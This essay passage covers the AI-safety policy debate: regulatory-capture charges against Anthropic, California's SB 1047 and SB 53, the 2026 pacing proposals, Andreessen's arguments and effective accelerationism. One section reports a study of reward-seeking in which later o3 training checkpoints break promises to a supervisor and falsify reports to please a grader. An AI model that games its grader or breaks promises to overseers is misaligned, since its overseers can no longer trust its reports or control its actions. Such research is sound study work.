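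Yann LeCun makes the accusation more personal. Futurism reported that in October 2023 he accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying". On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). He was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can monitor its use or take it back.

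The GPT-2 episode partly supports LeCun. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first withheld the full model as too dangerous. In a credibility test at Cornell University, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size, according to the Chinese outlet Guancha (2026). But OpenAI released the full model within a year, so it does not appear to have been campaigning to outlaw open models.

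Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever sought a ban. The company wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, Faisal reports. Those tests might still be harder on open models, because a very capable open model could never pass if passing required safeguards that no user can remove. Anthropic also did not sign a July 2026 letter defending open models that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). LeCun's word "illegal" therefore overstates Anthropic's position, but his worry has a basis, at least for the most capable models.

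Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng in 2023 that his departure from Google, which let him speak freely, was "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory" (SiliconANGLE). This refutes the idea that commercial interest explains every warning. It doesn't answer Andreessen's version, in which Hinton would be a "Baptist", a sincere believer. But a charge that can be made to fit any evidence is not worth much. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated".

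### What the companies did when bills arrived

If the leading companies want strict rules to shield them from competitors, they should support such rules when lawmakers write them. California's legislature passed two bills that can be used to test this prediction.

SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to keep the ability to shut the models down. It applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Ng, LeCun and Andreessen's firm. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some complaints about its costs were reasonable. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an analysis that leaned in the bill's favor, called it regrettable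 that legislators had dropped an exemption, a change that would raise costs for some developers behind the frontier. Even so, a company that can spend $100 million on one model is not a small start-up.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, was milder. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with the heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Two weeks later Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the established firms it is meant to restrain. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules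 with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

Campaign money is similarly split. Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president have funded Leading the Future, while Anthropic has funded the other side. So of the three companies LeCun named in 2023, only Anthropic has backed binding state rules, and those rules apply to Anthropic but not to most smaller firms.

OpenAI's conduct fits a different suspicion, that it supports regulation in general but resists specific bills. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 and, in July 2026, an international body to certify companies and safety standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for such a process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Ng's warning has most force against proposals like these. A duty to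 publish a safety plan is a small burden for a newcomer, especially one below a revenue threshold, but a certificate that every developer needs could keep it out of the market altogether.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

For a long time some critics accused Amodei of asking for too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticized him for describing a civilizational catastrophe and then proposing to start with transparency laws. In 2026 he and others in the industry asked for more. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). On 12 September Amodei called for slower progress, and the four biggest labs endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). At the end of that month the labs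 signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), while rejecting a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to build the next. An agency would stop models that reached certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh describes the blocking powers as close to a license to train, which is nearly what Ng had campaigned against in 2023. OpenAI's leaders published a call for limits the same day, but it specifies no role for government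 and no means of enforcement.

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he argued that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei had answered an earlier version of this charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei on this point, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily. But a restaurant doesn't cost billions to open, so Andreessen's banks are a closer comparison, because there too a few firms face high fixed costs. If legislators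 keep the exemptions, the small custom models Sacks described fall outside the rules. A well-funded newcomer that reaches the frontier is a harder case, because it would then need an agency's permission to go on.

The plan could both hurt and help Anthropic. A compulsory wait would bind the company with the strongest model first and give its rivals time to catch up. But a general slowdown could also preserve the leader's position, and the political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Anthropic is the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* he notes that Amodei was still not concerned enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion from Ng, because he doesn't trust companies with their own interests to police themselves.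 He points out that bank supervisors are effective because serious government penalties back them up.

Sacks has conceded that Anthropic's motive might be ideological, and argued in March 2026 that its proposals would help big companies regardless (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This is a better argument than one about motives, because anyone can check it against the text of a bill. But neither argument helps establish how likely people are to lose control of AI. A firm that removes asbestos profits when a school finds some in its ceiling, so someone else should do the inspection. Andreessen himself wrote that attacking people's motives is not enough. Ng has asked NIST and other public agencies to estimate the risks of AI, which would provide an outside assessment, and Amodei's plan also calls for outside testing. Their remaining disagreement is over whether anyone should be able to stop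 a company from training a model because of the findings.

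## Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists: the case for building faster

Marc Andreessen thinks nobody should be able to stop a company from training a model. He believes software has no goals of its own and that slowing its development leads to deaths. The founders of effective accelerationism want developers to have the same freedom, but for nearly the opposite reason. They expect intelligence to seek resources and spread beyond its human makers, and they want to help it do so.

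### The toaster argument

In June 2023 Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, often shortened to a16z. He went through five common fears about AI and dismissed four of them, accepting only that AI will help bad people do bad things. He called the first fear, that AI will decide to kill everyone, "a profound category error", which means crediting a thing with a property that its kind cannot have. His argument has three steps:

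1. Living beings have motives because billions of years of evolution prepared them to compete for survival.
2. AI is not alive. It is mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own, use and control.
3. So AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can.

Yann LeCun also traces the urge to dominate to evolution, but he plans to build machines with objectives, so he could not accept Andreessen's conclusion that AI has no goals. That conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that evolution gave animals their motives. A chess program pursues checkmate without being alive or feeling anything, and the case for worrying about loss of control requires only that machines can pursue goals in this way. The damage at Hugging Face did not depend on whether OpenAI's agents wanted anything the way a person does.

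The second step has a different flaw, which is that Andreessen treats human control as part of what AI is, when the question is whether people will keep that control. People can own a machine and still lose control of it, as when a car's brakes fail. Later in the essay he predicts that AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". He was warning about censorship, but software in that position could do great harm without any malice if its objective were badly chosen. His argument does work against the fear of a machine that turns on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films, and some public fear of AI looks like that.

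Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, accused him of a bait and switch. Andreessen promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and offers "the machine version of infinite love", then a few pages later denies that AI wants anything. Andreessen could reasonably answer that he meant only that the tutor will behave as a compassionate teacher would. But then a system can also behave as a determined person would without feeling determined. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that Andreessen had compared worried people to a cult instead of answering them.

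### Can anyone test the fear?

Andreessen's next objection, that the fear is unscientific, is harder to dismiss. He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" He also asked what would falsify it and how anyone would recognize that danger was near.

Nobody can safely test the whole claim, because confirming it would require the catastrophe to happen. Similarly, nobody can check Andreessen's own forecast that "a world infused with AI will be much safer" until AI has spread everywhere. But researchers can test some of the claims behind the fear, such as that training can leave a model misaligned.

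Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, attempted such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope that the model learns to do what they intend, but it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As with the agent in the coin experiment, the difference shows only when the grader rewards something other than what the developers intend.

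The researchers therefore gave models false information that separated the two. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards behavior A and users prefer behavior B. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. If *R* is how often a copy does A, the basic measure is:

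gap = *R*(grader wants A, users want B) − *R*(grader wants B, users want A)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows its users. To check the method, the team trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The measurements mostly identified the right party, but were weakest for the model trained to please users.

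The team then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one training run without safety training. The 14 coding tests measured harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions favored the grader's preferred style more, whether the documents said it conflicted with the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the gap changed much less.

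In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. In the documents this time, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty.

| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Gap |
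|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also had a much larger gap than the early one in a test that gave them an incentive to falsify reports. This gives Andreessen a testable hypothesis, because finding no growth in the gap would have counted against it. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise might serve as an early warning during training. That would partly answer his question about recognizing danger, but they have not yet shown that it works.

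The results don't show that models seek power, resist shutdown or feel a desire for reward. Pleasing a grader is very different from threatening humanity, and the late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. That is more reassuring where someone grades well than where nobody does. The evidence for a trend comes from one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not notice.

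### The lives that delay would cost

Andreessen wants to let companies of all sizes build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", with no regulatory barriers to open models, which anyone can download and modify. He would deal with criminals by enforcing existing laws and by using AI for defense, for instance against cyberattacks and biological weapons. He considers Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk and wants the United States and its allies to win the race. His support for open models works against that goal, since Chinese developers can download American ones too.

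In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) presented building AI faster as a moral duty. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". He named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. His main example of a disastrous delay was nuclear power, whose slow spread he blamed on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that developers should prove a technology safe before they use it.

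Andreessen is right that delay has victims, and that they are easy to overlook, because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a treatment had arrived a year earlier. But murder normally involves an intention to kill, which a regulator who holds back a drug for safety trials does not have. The accusation could also apply to deaths that AI causes. A writer in Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI could end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. Another critic, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, pointed out that Andreessen does not use the word "murder" for deaths caused by a lack of oversight.

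Suppose, as an invented example, that delaying AI by a year leads to 6 million deaths, roughly a tenth of all deaths worldwide in a year, but gives researchers time to reduce the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. Six million is 0.075% of 8 billion, so the expected number of lives saved equals the number lost if the delay cuts that chance by 0.075 percentage points. Whether a delay could lower the risk that much depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with, and so does the argument for building faster.

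| Chance of extinction without the delay | Share of that risk the delay must remove to break even |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 million (Ng's illustrative figure) | Cannot break even, because removing all the risk saves only 800 lives on average |

Someone who accepts Ng's figure should oppose this delay, even if it caused only a thousandth as many deaths. But anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support the delay unless they expect it to achieve almost nothing. It could achieve nothing if companies wasted the year, or do harm if a country that did not slow down took the lead with less careful systems, which is close to what Andreessen fears from China. A fuller calculation would also count future generations, which favors caution, and the other disasters AI might prevent, which favors speed.

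So the dispute depends largely on how probable the catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that probability. Andreessen's manifesto contains no estimate of either. He lists "existential risk" among the names of a decades-long "demoralization campaign" against technology. Rejecting the precautionary principle doesn't settle the matter, because this calculation can favor a delay even after counting every life that would be lost to it. His firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a podcast in which the firm's two founders discuss the text.

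### From thermodynamics to the will of the universe

Bayeslord and Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, set out the ideas of effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. Their argument starts from the physics of living things, which need a steady flow of energy. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter in such a flow can rearrange itself to absorb the energy and spread it out more effectively. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that a future is more likely if matter in it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use).

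They build the rest of their account on this tendency:

1. Organisms that copy themselves use up more free energy, so evolution is a special case of the tendency.
2. Intelligence speeds adaptation up, because it finds patterns that help an organism gain resources.
3. Companies and states also compete for resources, and capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilization. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence.
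4. People should help this process along, and so follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilizations.

The first three steps are claims about how the world works, and physics cannot get from them to the fourth, which is about what people ought to do. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor were right about the nutrients, that would not be a reason for her to die. Also, if physics guarantees the outcome, nobody needs to work for it, and if people can slow it down, they still have to decide whether they should.

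Thermodynamics also doesn't imply that faster is better. Under its second law, the total entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, but the law doesn't set how quickly entropy ought to increase. A forest fire releases in hours the energy that trees stored over decades, and few people would prefer the fire to the forest for that reason. Verdon and Bayeslord would presumably reply that they want civilization to keep growing, whereas a fire burns out. But if the goal is continued growth, survival matters more than speed, because a civilization that destroyed itself this century would capture far less energy than one that reached the stars a hundred years late.

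### Why they trust markets over regulators

Verdon and Bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher to argue against regulation. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every plant in a field is equally hardy, selection can't make the next generation hardier. They conclude that heavy regulation slows progress by making companies and technologies more alike. They add that regulators see only part of a complex economy and rely on crude models of it, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy can spoil everything below.

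Some of this is sensible, and Ng made a similar complaint about limits on computing power. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, which may be bad for everyone else, as when antibiotic-resistant bacteria spread in a hospital. Competition among AI systems would favor those that attract customers and gain resources, and these might include systems that are hard to switch off. Trial and error also works only if someone can learn from the errors and try again. Competitors can do this when a company fails, but a permanent loss of human control might leave nobody able to try a different approach.

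The two founders are not much troubled that machines might replace people. They profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist, meaning that he expects consciousness to move into non-biological forms to spread through space. They argue that nobody needs to fear "zombie" intelligence, which would be clever but unconscious, because conscious minds would outcompete it. They base this on the claim that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they give no evidence for it. If they are wrong, competition could fill the universe with machines that experience nothing, which would be a disaster by their own standards.

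### Where Andreessen and the accelerationists part

From outside, Andreessen and the effective accelerationists (e/acc) look like one movement. Andreessen put Beff Jezos and Bayeslord at the top of his manifesto's list of "patron saints", and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names him among the technology figures who have taken notice of e/acc. It also identifies AI safety as one of e/acc's chief adversaries. Both Andreessen and e/acc borrow from the philosopher Nick Land, who described technology and markets as a single machine that drives itself.

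Andreessen and the effective accelerationists disagree about whom AI serves. Andreessen wrote in the manifesto that "all the machines work for us" and that people will always be "the masters of technology". Verdon has described his movement as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Andreessen sees AI as a tool with no goals of its own, whereas Verdon and Bayeslord hold that intelligence exists because it helps its possessor gain resources and keep itself going. Their view is close to the instrumental convergence that worries safety researchers. Clear evidence that AI systems pursue their own goals would therefore refute Andreessen's category-error argument, but the accelerationists could take it as a sign that AI was developing as they intended.

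Andreessen wants AI built faster because he thinks it would save human lives, so a high enough chance that AI kills everyone should change his mind. A post-humanist might accept the same risk if intelligence carried on without people. Most voters presumably would not accept it, so e/acc benefits when people defend its policies in Andreessen's terms.

### Buterin's alternative and the debate in 2026

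Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares the accelerationists' enthusiasm for technology but wants to steer its development. He calls his position defensive acceleration, or d/acc. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, he discussed which defensive technologies people should speed up, including protection against disease and cyberattack. Andreessen also wants AI for defense, but he wants everything else developed as fast as possible too, an approach that depends on defenders keeping up.

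That bet looks better in some fields than in others. A program that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them, but the thief needs only one flaw, and repairs take time to reach every computer. If advanced AI favors attackers in this way, building everything faster makes the world more dangerous, and Buterin's ordering matters. Andreessen's plan carries less risk if AI favors defenders. Defensive work, such as building better sandboxes, would also help against rogue agents. But someone has to decide which technologies count as defensive, and the accelerationists distrust anyone with that power.

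Buterin and Verdon debated these questions in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast from Andreessen's firm. Verdon defended pushing AI forward as fast as possible, while Buterin argued for more care, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. They also discussed open source and decentralization, which spread power but make a dangerous model harder to recall. In July the physicist Steve Hsu released another interview with Verdon, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. Its chapter titles, which include "Accelerate or Die", "Doomers Power Centralization" and "EAC Physics Framework", suggest that Verdon's message has changed little.

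Extropic's letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce is less consistent with Verdon's doctrine. In 2022 he and Bayeslord trusted markets to find the best uses for new technology, and Andreessen's 2023 plan would have given AI start-ups no government assistance.
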